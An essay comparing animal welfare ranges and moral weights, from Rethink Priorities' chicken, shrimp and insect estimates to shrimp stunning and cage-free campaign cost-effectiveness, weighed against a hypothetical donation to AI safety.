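A welfare range compares how intensely two animals can feel at a given moment. It doesn't account for how long they live, so if a chicken's welfare range is a third of a human's, it doesn't follow that three chickens are worth one person. It also differs from a moral weight, which is how much an animal's welfare counts beside the same amount of time in a human life. The two are equal only if equal amounts of welfare matter equally, whoever feels them.

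### How Rethink Priorities got its numbers

The philosopher Bob Fischer led Rethink Priorities' moral weight project from May 2021 to February 2023. He and his colleagues assumed hedonism, the view that welfare consists entirely of good and bad experiences, and unitarianism, the view that equal amounts of welfare count equally.

Nobody can measure the intensity of an animal's pain directly, so Rethink Priorities started from what pleasure and pain might be for. Depending on the theory, these feelings help animals recognise what is good or bad for them, choose between options, or learn. The team searched the scientific literature on 11 farmed species for more than 90 traits that might indicate complex thought, complex decisions or a rich emotional life. These traits include parental care, a concept of self, and reversal learning, which is the ability to drop a behaviour that used to bring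 a reward and switch to another. The team found many gaps in the research, especially on invertebrates and on emotional traits, and rarely found evidence that an animal lacked a trait.

The team then used several models to turn this evidence into welfare ranges. Brobin (2026), in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, describes three:

- The additive model gives a species a wider range the more traits it has.
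- The neurophysiological model uses the number and density of an animal's neurons.
- The equality model gives every species the same range.

The team left the equality model out of its 2023 estimates because critics could accuse it of biasing the results in favour of animals, so Brobin is probably describing a later version. For the 2023 estimates, the team combined the remaining models in a simulation. It also allowed for the possibility that some animals experience more moments per second than people do, which helps explain why some of the upper limits below exceed 1. Finally, it adjusted for the probability that each species is sentient.

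| Species | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0 to 0.568 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |
| Black soldier flies | 0.013 | 0 to 0.196 |
| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 |

These figures already include the probability of sentience, so multiplying by it again would count it twice. The project's technical document, *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, gives a mean probability of 0.925 for pigs, 0.876 for chickens and 0.466 for bees. Doubt about sentience therefore roughly halves the estimate for bees and reduces it less for pigs and chickens. Doubt about the welfare range can change an estimate far more, which is why a contributor to *Discussions of p sentience of small animals miss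 the point* would assume sentience and study the range instead.

Expected value calculations require the mean, not the median, and for some species the two differ widely. Shrimp score above 1.149 in 5% of the simulations and between 0.031 (the median) and 1.149 in another 45%, so their mean score must be at least 0.07, more than twice the median.

The team puts little trust in the exact figures. For example, it finds it implausible that bees have a wider welfare range than salmon, but it kept that result because it had no principled way to correct it. On reflection, it is 65% confident that, if hedonism is true and the animals are sentient, the welfare ranges of humans and the vertebrates it studied are within a factor of ten of each other. It is 60% confident that the invertebrates' welfare ranges are within a factor of a hundred of those vertebrates'.

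Fischer (2024) revised the estimates in *Weighing animal welfare*, and he has since said that the team stands behind only what is in the book. The book's mean estimates are 0.44 for pigs, 0.40 for chickens, 0.24 for carp and 0.073 for black soldier flies. People citing the book have given both 0.08 and 0.27 for shrimp. Insect farms mostly raise larvae, but the book has no estimate for them, so the team no longer stands behind its silkworm figure.

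No newer set of estimates has replaced the book's. In January 2026 Rethink Priorities had no further work scheduled, which it attributes to a lack of funding. *Do we need a new Moral Weights Project?* discusses keeping the data already collected but combining it in a new way. The chicken figure has changed little, so 0.332 remains a reasonable summary of the project's view, but the older figures for fish, shrimp and flies now look low by the project's own standards.

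### One hen's year in a cage

Rethink Priorities gives the example of a hen who spends a year halfway to her worst state. At the 2023 median of 0.332, her suffering that year equals 0.332 × 0.5 = 0.166 DALYs, or the loss of 61 days of healthy human life.

Weighting animals by neuron count gives a much smaller figure. A chicken has about 220 million neurons and a person about 86 billion, a ratio of 0.0026. Multiplying by the 0.876 probability that chickens are sentient lowers the weight to 0.0022. The table uses one in 100,000 as its near-zero weight.

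| Weight given to a hen | Cost of a year in a cage | Gain from a cage-free year | Caged years equal to one DALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.332 (2023 median) | 61 days | 30 days | 6 |
| 0.0022 (neuron count) | 10 hours | 5 hours | about 900 |
| 0.00001 (near zero) | under 3 minutes | about 80 seconds | 200,000 |

The neuron-count weight is about 150 times smaller than the median but still just inside Rethink Priorities' 90% range. So someone can accept the whole project and still think there is a small chance that a hen counts for this little. The weight near zero is harder to reconcile with the project. Anyone who holds it must be almost certain that hens feel nothing, think that they feel extremely faintly, or believe that a hen's pain matters very little however intense it is. Evidence about hens bears only on the first two beliefs.

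### Why not count neurons?

Adam Shriver, who worked on the project, argues against relying on neuron counts to compare how much animals feel. The counts appeal to people because scientists can measure them, and because it seems natural that an animal with a bigger brain would feel more. But many neurons may serve purely intellectual tasks, such as arithmetic, and contribute nothing to feeling. Neurons also differ in size, firing rate and number of connections, so two animals with the same count could feel very differently. Rethink Priorities adds that some ways of using neuron counts would raise its estimates for invertebrates.

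A large brain might also contain several conscious systems, each with its own experiences. A person in pain would then contain several sufferers, and neuron counts could matter even if they didn't affect how intense each experience was. The team considered this hypothesis too controversial to include.

The disagreement can be reduced to a single number. In a reply to Brobin, Vasco Grilo raised each animal's neuron count to a power and found that an exponent of 0.188 fits the figures in Fischer's book well. If *n* is a chicken's neuron count as a fraction of a person's, or 0.0026, then

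*welfare range = n^k*

At *k* = 0.188 this gives about 0.33 for chickens. The square root (*k* = 0.5) gives 0.05, a simple count (*k* = 1) gives 0.0026, and *k* = 2 gives less than one in 100,000. Grilo considers any exponent from 0 to 2 reasonable. But the good fit doesn't show that neurons cause feeling. Brobin suggests that animals may simply need more neurons to have more of the mental abilities that the additive model counts.

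Shriver's objections are good reasons not to weigh an animal's suffering by a simple neuron count. But they don't show that the true exponent is low, so a donor who rejects neuron counts still has no independent evidence for an exponent of 0.332.

### Can anyone compare pain across species?

According to the website for *Weighing Animal Welfare*, there is no accepted method for comparing welfare across species, because the standard tools are designed for comparisons within one species. In *Bob Fischer on comparing the welfare of humans, chickens, pigs, octopuses, bees*, Fischer discusses how hard a hen will work to reach a nest box before she lays. Researchers can observe this to learn how much she wants the nest box compared with other things she could work for, but not how her frustration compares with a person's.

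The third number in the formula has a similar problem. Rethink Priorities made up the 50% for its illustration, and most tools for assessing welfare don't produce a percentage that could go in the formula. The Welfare Footprint Institute's *Frequently asked questions* describes one attempt to do better, in which researchers estimate how long each kind of pain lasts and how intense it is. But combining those scores with a welfare range could discount an animal's pain twice. A reader of Rethink Priorities' estimates pointed out that the institute defines its worst categories by how completely the pain takes over an animal's attention. If a hen's pain takes up all her attention by definition, it may be wrong to discount it again because she has a smaller brain.

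Brobin criticises the models themselves. The team recorded most traits as present or absent, so shrimp and bonobos both count as social, though bonobos probably have much more complex social lives. A list of 5,000 narrower abilities might favour cleverer animals. The results would also change if some traits multiply each other's effects instead of adding to them. Other experts would have chosen different weights.

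Fischer accepted all these limitations. He said that filling the gaps in research on fish and flies would raise their scores, while grading traits by degree would lower some scores. He called the models "toy models" that nobody should trust on their own. He said they make sense only alongside more general arguments that animals' pains are probably not very different from ours, and a rule against assuming differences between species without justification.

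The estimates depend heavily on that rule. Someone who assumes, until shown otherwise, that an animal with far fewer neurons probably feels less will start from a lower figure, and the list of traits is too weak as evidence to raise it much. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, published an adjustment that combined the estimates with his own prior belief. Fischer replied that people should mostly ignore such priors because they tend to reflect how much a person cares about chickens, not how intensely chickens feel. He has a point about bias, but he also needs to defend his own starting point. In *New Open Access Book*, Fischer stands by a more modest claim than the table's, that many farmed animals can probably feel pains "that aren't that much less intense" than human ones.

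A donor can't avoid comparing species. Faunalytics' *The Moral Weight Project Explained* points out that anyone who divides resources between species is already comparing them, usually without examining how.

### If pain isn't all that matters

Many people think a good life also includes things like freedom, achievement and love. If animals can't have most of these goods, a person's life can go better or worse in ways that a hen's can't. A reader called Joel raised this objection to the 2023 estimates and said they would not hold under other theories of welfare.

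Rethink Priorities thinks that rejecting hedonism might lower its estimates by about two thirds, but not by much more, because pleasure and pain are very important on most theories. That would lower the chicken median from 0.332 to 0.11. Fischer told Joel that even if goods other than pleasure and pain made a human's welfare range 100 times larger relative to an animal's, corporate campaigns would still look very good in many calculations. Dividing 0.332 by 100 gives 0.0033, which is close to the neuron-count weight, so anyone who accepts Fischer's reply should also hesitate to dismiss farm campaigns just because they prefer to weight animals by neuron count.

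Other theories favour animals. If welfare means flourishing as a member of one's own species, as Aristotle's followers hold, a hen may be able to flourish as fully as a person, which would make her welfare range 1. So rejecting hedonism doesn't always lower an animal's weight, though the theories most people have in mind when they object to hedonism probably would lower it.

### If equal pain doesn't deserve equal concern

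Suppose a hen and a person feel the same pain for the same length of time. Unitarians hold that the two pains are equally bad, because pain is bad for how it feels, whatever the sufferer's species. They can still treat hens and people differently, because a person may also lose wages, worry about her children or remember the pain for years, and those harms count too.

Their opponents think some individuals' welfare matters more than others'. The philosopher Shelly Kagan has defended a version in which moral status rises with mental sophistication, so the same pain is worse when a person feels it than when a hen does. The usual objection is that newborns and people with severe cognitive disabilities would then have lower status than other people. Kagan can reply that status also depends on what someone could have been, but critics ask why that should matter to a being that is in pain now.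 Rethink Priorities considers such hierarchies very hard to defend, but a donor who accepts one can still use the organization's figures by dividing them by whatever factor she thinks status justifies.

If a person's status outranks any amount of animal welfare, no factor for weighing animal suffering against human suffering will work. Philosophers call this lexical priority, because a dictionary puts every word that starts with *a* before every word that starts with *b*, whatever letters follow. Some hold this view because they think people can reason about how to live and be held responsible for what they do, which gives them a dignity that can't be traded against anything else. Others hold it on religious grounds.

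Giving people strict priority over animals has consequences that few supporters of the view accept. The slightest chance of sparing someone a headache would take precedence over sparing a billion pigs from torture. The view would also rule out spending money on animals as long as that money might do a person any good. A supporter can limit the priority to serious harms such as death, but then has to say how small a person's risk of death can be and still take precedence over the torture of the pigs.

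A more common and more defensible view limits what we may do to people. In 1974 Robert Nozick discussed a position he summed up as "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". On such a view, it would be wrong to kill a person to save any number of hens. But a donor who believes human life is sacrosanct can still give to a cage-free campaign rather than a charity that helps people, because declining to fund a good cause is not the same as killing someone.

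### What the weights change in the choice between animals and AI

If AI safety affects only people, the result of the comparison can depend on how much weight a hen's suffering gets relative to a human's. If every farmed land animal suffers as much as the caged hen, a 10% chance that AI kills everyone is as bad as five years of today's farming when the hen's weight is 0.332, and as bad as roughly 750 years when the weight is based on neuron count.

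The choice of weight has a similar effect on a single gift. The invented $1 million gift to AI safety saves 80 lives in expectation, or 3,200 years of human life at 40 years each. Suppose that the same money, spent on a campaign, would give a million hens one cage-free year each, though real campaign costs may differ. On these figures, the campaign does more good if a hen's weight is above about 0.013, and AI safety does more below that. The 2023 median favors the campaign and the neuron-count weight favors AI safety, and both weights are plausible.

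Suppose that how advanced AI arrives also determines how well later animals live. If it goes well, 40 billion farmed animals a year benefit as much as a hen who leaves her cage. Over 25,000 years, this improves 10¹⁵ animal-years. The gift has the same one in 100 million chance of causing this outcome, so it improves 10 million animal-years in expectation, ten times as many as the campaign. If human survival instead makes animals worse off by the same amount, the effect is equally large but negative. The table gives the value of each option in DALYs, with every future animal weighted like a hen.

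| Weight | Campaign | AI safety, no effect on animals | AI safety, animals better off | AI safety, animals worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.332 | 83,000 | 3,200 | 833,200 | −826,800 |
| 0.0022 | 560 | 3,200 | 8,800 | −2,400 |
| 0.00001 | 2.5 | 3,200 | 3,225 | 3,175 |

If AI safety makes later animals better off, it beats the campaign whatever weight animal suffering gets, because a higher weight raises the value of helping those animals just as much as the value of helping the campaign's hens. The donor can then compare the gifts by how many animals each helps and how likely it is to help them, without settling how a hen compares with a person. The same is true when she compares a campaign with work on AI for animals, since both are meant to benefit animals.

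If AI safety makes later animals worse off, the moral weight given to their suffering matters again. At weights above about 0.0013, a gift to AI safety harms animals more than it benefits people. A donor who shares Buhler's doubts about how human survival affects animals therefore can't ignore moral weights unless she gives people strict priority, in which case the effects on animals would matter only as a tie-breaker.

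Even in the favourable case, the weights cancel only if both gifts help the same kind of animal. If the future animals are mostly shrimp or insects, the donor still has to compare them with hens. By Rethink Priorities' 2023 median estimates, one hen counts as much as 11 shrimp. If a shrimp has about a millionth as many neurons as a person, weighting animals by neuron count makes one hen count as much as about 2,600 shrimp.

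## Whether fish, shrimp and insects outweigh AI catastrophe in expected value

Farms kill hundreds of billions of fish and shrimp every year, and perhaps trillions of insects. If these animals can suffer, and each counts for even a small fraction of a person, their total suffering could outweigh the expected loss from an AI catastrophe.

### Evidence that they can feel

UK animal welfare law already covered fish in 2021, because it protected all vertebrates. That year the philosopher Jonathan Birch led a review of whether it should also cover octopuses and their relatives, and decapods, the group that includes crabs, lobsters and shrimp. Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021), in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, drew on more than 300 studies and looked for eight signs:

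1. The animal has nociceptors, which are nerve cells that detect damage.
2. Some of its brain regions combine information from different sources.
3. Its nociceptors connect to those regions.
4. Painkillers or local anaesthetics change how it responds to damage.
5. It weighs a threat against a possible reward.
6. It protects itself from injury in flexible ways.
7. It learns to associate one thing with another, beyond simply getting used to a stimulus or becoming more sensitive to it.
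8. It values painkillers or anaesthetics when injured.

No single sign is proof, and an animal that feels nothing could easily have nociceptors. Birch and colleagues called the evidence substantial if they had high confidence in at least three signs, strong if in five, and very strong if in seven. Octopuses reached seven and true crabs five. *Methods for quantifying and prioritizing shrimp welfare threats* (McKay and McAuliffe, 2024) puts penaeid shrimp at 92% of farmed shrimp. For this family, Birch and colleagues had high confidence in only one sign, the nociceptors. They had medium confidence in the fourth sign and low or very low confidence in the rest, mostly because hardly anyone had studied these shrimp. They still recommended protecting all decapods, partly because a law that covered some shrimp and not others would be confusing.

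The few experiments on farmed species are hard to interpret. When breeders cut the eyestalks of whiteleg shrimp, the main farmed species, the shrimp swim erratically and flick their tails, but less so if they have had the anaesthetic lidocaine (Velzeboer, *The shrimp bet*, 2026). That could mean the lidocaine relieves pain, or only that it makes them move less. In another experiment, shrimp from a different family groomed an antenna that researchers had treated with acid or caustic soda, and an anaesthetic reduced the grooming. A later study found no such grooming in a close relative of the whiteleg shrimp, even with stronger chemicals. Velzeboer also reports that in a 2024 book Birch no longer considered penaeid shrimp likely enough to be sentient to need precautions, and instead classed them as a priority for research. One reason was that the brain regions that should combine information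 look shrunken in whiteleg shrimp.

Velzeboer has worked on chicken welfare since 2017 and says he isn't neutral. Bob Fischer, who led Rethink Priorities' work on welfare ranges, replied that small brain regions can work well and that the chemicals in the later study may have been too extreme for the shrimp to process normally. He agreed that the evidence for whiteleg shrimp is thin, but thought that signs of pain in crabs and lobsters make pain in shrimp more likely. Rethink Priorities' probability of about 0.43 that shrimp are sentient depends heavily on this inference. As *SOS I'm about to become a shrimp mad scientist* points out, it assumes that shrimp are as likely to be sentient as crabs.

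Insects do better on the same test. Velzeboer reports that Birch and colleagues, in a separate review, had high or very high confidence that flies and mosquitoes meet six of the criteria and that ants meet four. But insect farms mostly raise larvae, which Birch puts in the same research category as penaeid shrimp. Souter (2023), in *What is the current state of evidence for farmed insect sentience?*, found little research on the minds of farmed insects. The entomologist Meghan Barrett notes that some insect larvae have nociceptors that respond to acid, which meets only the first criterion.

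It is also unclear how intense any such pain would be. Velzeboer cites reports of a locust that kept feeding while a mantis ate it, and of a moth that stayed asleep when someone pinned it to a tree. Barrett and Fischer object that these are anecdotes and that nobody has surveyed how insects usually respond to injury. *Might intense agony be widespread* argues that if a mechanism requiring fewer resources than extreme pain could make a simple animal act urgently just as well, evolution should favour it. The evidence that fish feel pain is stronger, and even Velzeboer finds it increasingly persuasive.

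### A year of deaths on farms

Adding up the suffering requires a scale for pain. The Welfare Footprint Institute sorts pain into four categories, and Vasco Grilo, who writes about charity cost-effectiveness, gives each one an intensity in *Cost-effectiveness of Shrimp Welfare Project’s Humane Slaughter Initiative*. In his scheme, an hour of annoying pain cancels out six minutes of an extremely happy life, an hour of hurtful pain cancels an hour, and an hour of disabling pain cancels 10 hours. An hour of excruciating pain cancels 100,000 hours, or more than 11 years. The yearly total is then

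*DALYs = (animals killed) × (probability of sentience) × (welfare range if sentient) × (years of happy life that the pain of one death cancels)*

Grilo assumes that a shrimp suffocating in air suffers 30 minutes of disabling pain and about 7.6 minutes of excruciating pain. If 95% of shrimp die this way and the rest die faster in ice slurry, the average death cancels 1.37 years. Rethink Priorities' median weight for shrimp, 0.031, already includes the probability of sentience, but splitting it into 0.43 and a welfare range of 0.072 shows what each contributes:

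*440 billion × 0.43 × 0.072 × 1.37 = 19 billion DALYs a year*

For insects, Rethink Priorities' 2023 median for black soldier flies was 0.013, which a 10% chance of sentience and a welfare range of 0.13 would produce. Estimates of how long larvae spend in pain as they die are lacking. If each larva suffers 10 seconds of excruciating pain, its death cancels 0.032 years:

*1.9 trillion × 0.1 × 0.13 × 0.032 = 0.8 billion DALYs a year*

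If all 130 billion farmed fish had the median weight for carp and suffered 4.4 minutes of excruciating pain, Grilo's figure for suffocating trout, their deaths would add about 10 billion DALYs a year. The three groups together would then total about 30 billion DALYs a year, close to the expected loss of 33 billion years of life from a 10% chance of human extinction.

The table changes one input at a time.

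| Change | Shrimp, DALYs a year | Insects, DALYs a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 billion | 0.8 billion |
| Lowest and highest number of animals | 10 to 33 billion | 0.15 to 2.9 billion |
| Probability of sentience ten times lower | 1.9 billion | 80 million |
| Shorter deaths (ice slurry for all shrimp, one second of pain for insects) | 0.9 billion | 80 million |
| Excruciating pain 48 times as intense as hurtful pain, instead of 100,000 times | 16 million | 0.4 million |
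| Welfare range proportional to neuron count | 260,000 | about 600 |

The last row assumes that a shrimp has a millionth as many neurons as a person and a larva a ten-millionth. The welfare range matters most, followed by the intensity of excruciating pain. The number of animals, which makes the problem look so large, changes the shrimp total only about threefold.

These figures exclude suffering before slaughter. Grilo calculates that crowding and ammonia cause about 13 times as much suffering as death in ice slurry, which would add roughly 12 billion DALYs to the first shrimp figure. Using mean instead of median weights would raise that figure further. But the comparison with AI also omits future people.

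### The stunning programme

The Shrimp Welfare Project buys electrical stunners for shrimp producers. In 2024 Aaron Boddy, its chief strategy officer, said each machine cost $55,000 and a producer had to commit to stunning at least 120 million shrimp a year in return. That is about 2,200 shrimp a year per dollar. The current should make the shrimp unconscious within one or two seconds, and workers then move them to ice, where they die. The charity also presses retailers to require stunning, and its work with Tesco has led to 1.6 billion more shrimp being stunned each year, according to *The case for giving to the Shrimp Welfare Project*.

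Birch and colleagues concluded in 2021 that stunning decapods was better than nothing, but wanted more research on small ones. *Behavioural and neurological profiles after electrical stunning and cold shock* (Somerville, Ellis and colleagues, 2027) has since compared whiteleg shrimp stunned before going into ice slurry with shrimp put straight into it. According to Shrimp Welfare Project's *University of Stirling Study (2026)*, the stunned shrimp flicked their tails once and went still, while the others flicked repeatedly and twitched. The stunned shrimp's brains also stopped responding sooner. This is good evidence that stunning shortens whatever shrimp feel in the slurry, although it can't show that they feel anything.

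Most of the benefit in Grilo's estimate comes from shrimp that would otherwise suffocate. Boddy told him that producers often dip crates of shrimp into ice slurry for only a few seconds, so the animals die of suffocation or crushing. Stunning doesn't improve the rest of a shrimp's life. Grilo worried that if stunning led producers to raise more shrimp, the extra lives could cancel out the gain for shrimp that would have died in proper ice slurry. Boddy thought this unlikely because stunning adds to costs without raising output.

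Animal Charity Evaluators' *Shrimp Welfare Project* estimates, with very high uncertainty, that the programme spares 10,000 shrimp a worse death per dollar. Grilo's estimate uses 15,000, ten times the 1,500 shrimp per dollar that the charity was then reaching each year. He has since guessed that a donation brings stunning forward by about 7.5 years, which gives 10,500. His estimates of how much good each dollar does vary far more than these figures.

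| Grilo's estimate, DALYs per dollar | What he had changed |
|---|---|
| 433 | First version, 2024 |
| 431 | Disabling pain ten times less intense |
| 639 | 95% of the shrimp would otherwise suffocate, up from 62.5% |
| 20.6 | Welfare range from the square root of neuron count, 0.001 instead of 0.031 |
| 0.00002 to 20.6 | Neuron count raised to powers from 0.5 to 1.5 |

The widely discussed figure of 431 is therefore out of date. The page with the original estimate now gives 639, but Grilo had abandoned the welfare range behind it by 2025, when he used 20.6 in *Cost-effectiveness of electrically stunning rainbow trout*. The range he gave in 2026, shown in the last row, spans a factor of a million. At the bottom of that range, the stunning programme does about a six-hundredth as much good per dollar as GiveWell's recommended charities, and at the top it does 1,670 times as much.

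### What 431 DALYs per dollar would mean

If stunners avert 431 DALYs per dollar, spending $1 billion on them would avert 431 billion DALYs. The 8.2 billion people alive today have about 330 billion years of life left, assuming 40 years each. By this estimate, spending $1 billion on stunners would do more good than saving all of them from certain death.

One reply is that the programme could never use $1 billion at that rate. At 15,000 shrimp per dollar, $1 billion would have to help 15 trillion shrimp, about 34 years of the world's farmed production. At Boddy's prices, stunners for all the 440 billion shrimp farmed each year would cost about $200 million, ignoring repairs and the many farms too small to promise 120 million shrimp a year. This limited room for funding is a good reason not to multiply the per-dollar estimate by a billion.

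That limit doesn't make the estimate believable, though, because the donor's $1 million would fit easily within it. At 431 DALYs per dollar, her gift would do as much good as saving almost 11 million people, while the hypothetical gift to AI safety saves 80 in expectation. With Grilo's inputs, sparing about 1,100 shrimp from suffocation does as much good as saving a child from malaria, if a child's death counts as 51 DALYs.

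Nearly all of this comes from the intensity Grilo assigns to excruciating pain, which accounts for more than 99.9% of the harm he attributes to suffocation. He set that intensity at 100,000, a guess based on the trade-offs he would make himself. That value implies that 0.86 seconds of being severely burned cancels a day of an extremely happy life. A reader who questioned this said he would gladly accept 0.8 seconds of such pain to keep a day of healthy life, though many hours of it might bring him close to Grilo's ratio. Grilo admitted that there was basically no data on the question. The ratio of 48 in the earlier table comes from his reading of figures used by Ambitious Impact, which helps start new charities. He thinks 48 is far too low because it makes 20 minutes of excruciating pain only as bad as 16 hours of hurtful pain.

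He also argued that people shouldn't reject a result just because it is unintuitive. It is unintuitive that the price of a BMW could save ten lives, but people don't usually dismiss GiveWell's estimates for that reason. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because researchers can count how many children die with and without bed nets but can't count units of shrimp suffering. An absurd result is a fair reason to recheck the guesses behind it, and here the guesses are the weakest part of the calculation.

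The figure doesn't show that shrimp are the best cause or that stunning them is a waste of money. Even if excruciating pain were 100 times less intense than Grilo assumed, his original estimate would still have made stunning over 400 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's charities. Only a much smaller welfare range, or much milder pain combined with a low chance of sentience, would reverse that result.

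*A very simple case for giving to shrimp* tries to avoid converting to DALYs. Suppose you could spare 100 shrimp from suffocation by spending a minute of your time. If your time is worth $15 an hour, that minute costs you 25 cents, and giving 25 cents to the stunning programme would help nearly 40 times as many shrimp. This is a good argument for someone who would spend the minute and is deciding whether to give anything to shrimp, but it can't show whether she should give to shrimp instead of hens or AI safety.

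### Doubt about minds and doubt about events

The cases for AI safety and for shrimp both depend on multiplying an enormous stake by a probability that nobody can measure, but the probability is much larger for shrimp. Rethink Priorities' *Prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience* puts the chance that small invertebrates are sentient closer to 0.1 than to anything tiny. A comment on a forum poll about whiteleg shrimp compares the probability of shrimp sentience used by Ambitious Impact with the chance that a voter in a small, evenly divided US state decides a close national election. The voter's chance is at best one in 3 million, and the shrimp probability is 1.4 million times as high. The hypothetical AI safety donation has a one in 100 million chance of preventing extinction, which is much lower than either.

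The probability of an AI catastrophe may be quite high, but the chance that one donor's gift prevents it is tiny. With shrimp, the stunners will almost certainly run, and the main doubt is whether shrimp are sentient. That doubt applies to the whole species at once, so stunning twice as many whiteleg shrimp doubles the benefit if they are sentient but doesn't make it any more likely that the donor has helped anyone.

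If whiteleg shrimp turned out to trade off avoiding pain against getting food, the probability that they are sentient should rise, and Velzeboer says he would find shrimp welfare a bit more compelling. No experiment, though, can settle how intense their pain is compared with a human's. Some of the uncertainty about an AI catastrophe will resolve as the technology develops, but possibly too late to act on.

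A cause with still larger stakes could displace either of these. Velzeboer points out that anyone who accepts the case for shrimp should find the case for insects stronger, since some estimates put the number killed by agriculture, including through pesticides and lost habitat, at 3.5 quadrillion a year. Grilo went further in 2025, when he recommended a research fund run by the charity evaluator CEARCH over the stunning programme because he estimated that each dollar would prevent 5 billion years of life for mites, springtails, roundworms and other soil animals. Assuming those lives are bad, which he was very unsure about, he calculated that the fund was about 3,400 times as cost-effective. By 2026 he said he didn't know whether stunning shrimp improved welfare once he counted its effects on the soil. A reader called Haven objected that after a certain point the uncertainty in such indirect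 effects dominates the calculation. Haven would rather fund a range of good projects than move everything to the one with the highest estimate.

### Rules that avoid risk

A donor can reject plain expected value without dismissing small animals. Rethink Priorities examined three kinds of risk aversion and found that they have different effects on the case for helping small animals.

Someone who most wants to avoid the worst outcomes should give more weight to shrimp and insects, because in the worst case trillions of them are sentient and suffering. The same goal is also a reason to prevent an AI catastrophe.

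A donor who most wants her gift to make a difference should prefer to help hens or people. One way to model this preference is to square the probability of success. Shrimp with a 0.43 chance of sentience then count at 0.18, which removes 57% of the value of helping them. Squaring the AI safety gift's one in 100 million chance of success cuts its value from 80 expected lives to less than a millionth of a life. By the same rule, a donor who turns down shrimp because they may not be sentient has a much stronger reason to turn down AI safety.

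Under this rule, the value of the same work depends on how many donors fund it, which it shouldn't. If a million donors each gave $1 million and the effects added up, they would together have a 1% chance of preventing extinction. Their gifts would be worth less than one life in total if judged separately, but 800,000 lives if judged as a single project. *Better difference-making views* adds that almost every project has some chance of doing harm, so a donor who gives extra weight to that chance may end up doing nothing.

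The third attitude is a dislike of unknown odds. It counts against prioritizing shrimp, whose probability of sentience is partly inferred from crabs, and AI safety, where estimates of the risk vary widely. *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving?* argues that this dislike and risk aversion can each justify giving to several charities instead of only the most promising one.

Laura Duffy compared causes under several of these attitudes in Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*. She found that, even without risk aversion, work on existential risk had to lower the risk by more than 0.015 percentage points per $1 billion to do ten times as much good as the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. The invented AI safety gift falls short of that by a factor of 15. With welfare ranges close to Rethink Priorities' own, only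 her most implausible existential risk project did ten times as much good as cage-free campaigns or a hypothetical project to reduce ammonia in shrimp ponds. Her other existential risk projects did about as much good as these, or about a tenth as much. Rethink Priorities now uses several decision rules alongside expected value to find options that do well under most of them. Duffy's work suggests that chicken campaigns are one such option if only the next few generations count, but a donor who counts the far future can't rely on that result.

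Betting on shrimp also leaves less money for other animals. Matt Ball (2025), in *Science Suffering and Shrimp*, complains that shrimp advocacy raised more in a few months than One Step for Animals, which campaigns for chickens, had received in over 11 years. One Step will probably close within a few years for lack of money. A commenter on Velzeboer's essay answered that mammals, birds and fish still receive far more funding than shrimp. Velzeboer would put most money into severe suffering that is beyond reasonable doubt, and keep a small share for research on shrimp and better slaughter standards.

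## What a dollar buys in farm animal campaigns and in AI safety

A corporate campaign targets a company that buys a lot of eggs or chicken and has a reputation to protect. Campaigners usually start by asking the company in private to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a certain date. If it refuses, they may publish footage from its suppliers' farms or protest outside its shops until it pledges to do so. They then follow its progress reports and apply pressure again if it falls behind. In October 2026, for example, more than fifty advocates gathered in Bangkok to press ten international companies that had promised to go cage-free worldwide by 2025, according to a campaigners' press release, LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026).

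Companies break some of their pledges, and some hens would have left their cages without any campaign. Most estimates of what a dollar achieves therefore use some version of this formula:

*hen-years per dollar = (hens covered by pledges) × (share of pledges kept) × (years by which campaigns bring the change forward) ÷ (cost in dollars)*

A hen-year is one year in the life of one hen.

### Estimates of hens helped per dollar

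The best-known estimate comes from Saulius Šimčikas, who worked it out for Rethink Priorities. Šimčikas (2019), in *Corporate campaigns affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar*, covered the pledges that all charities had won in all countries between 2005 and 2018, for both laying hens and chickens raised for meat. A later replication on the forum, *Explaining the discrepancies in cost effectiveness ratings*, lists his middle values for cage-free pledges. They are 310 million hens that would otherwise have been in cages, 64% of pledges kept, 15 years of effect and $57 million spent:

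*310 million × 0.64 × 15 ÷ 57 million = 52 hen-years per dollar*

That is close to 54, the figure people usually quote from his full model. The number of years is one of the largest uncertainties, and Šimčikas gives a range of 4 to 36. He also left out the later cost to campaigners of making companies keep their promises, and he warned that the figure describes the average effect of past spending, not the effect of an additional dollar.

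The Humane League, which runs many of these campaigns, estimates that each dollar it spent on them from 2015 to 2024 spared about two hens from cages. The charity counts only eggs that companies have actually switched to cage-free, shares the credit with other groups and includes the cost of enforcing pledges. It doesn't multiply by years, because it thinks hens have almost no chance of leaving cages unless advocates force the change. A donor who expects cages to disappear anyway in 15 years can multiply the two hens by 15 to get about 30 hen-years per dollar, well within Šimčikas's range. The charity has not published the data behind its estimate, so outsiders can't check it.

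The Humane League cites Animal Charity Evaluators' figure of 11 hens per dollar. An older Animal Charity Evaluators brief, *What is the effect of cage-free corporate outreach on egg-laying hens’ welfare?*, says a dollar probably affects at least nine hen-years, but that number comes from Šimčikas, so it isn't independent support.

In 2024 Anima International hired Šimčikas and Nuño Sempere to assess its programmes in Poland. Šimčikas estimated that its past cage-free work had helped 193 hens per dollar and that its future work would help 53. Many inputs were the intuitions of Anima's own staff. The past figure is also higher because some early campaigners worked for little or no pay. It drops to 107 under assumptions closer to those of the head of the Polish branch.

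| Estimate | Work covered | Result per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Šimčikas, 2019 | All cage-free and meat chicken pledges, 2005 to 2018 | 9 to 120 chicken-years |
| The Humane League | Its own cage-free campaigns, 2015 to 2024 | About 2 hens |
| Animal Charity Evaluators | Cage-free campaigns | 11 hens |
| Šimčikas, Anima in Poland | Past cage-free work | 193 hens, 225 hen-years |
| Šimčikas, Anima in Poland | Future cage-free work | 53 hens, 62 hen-years |

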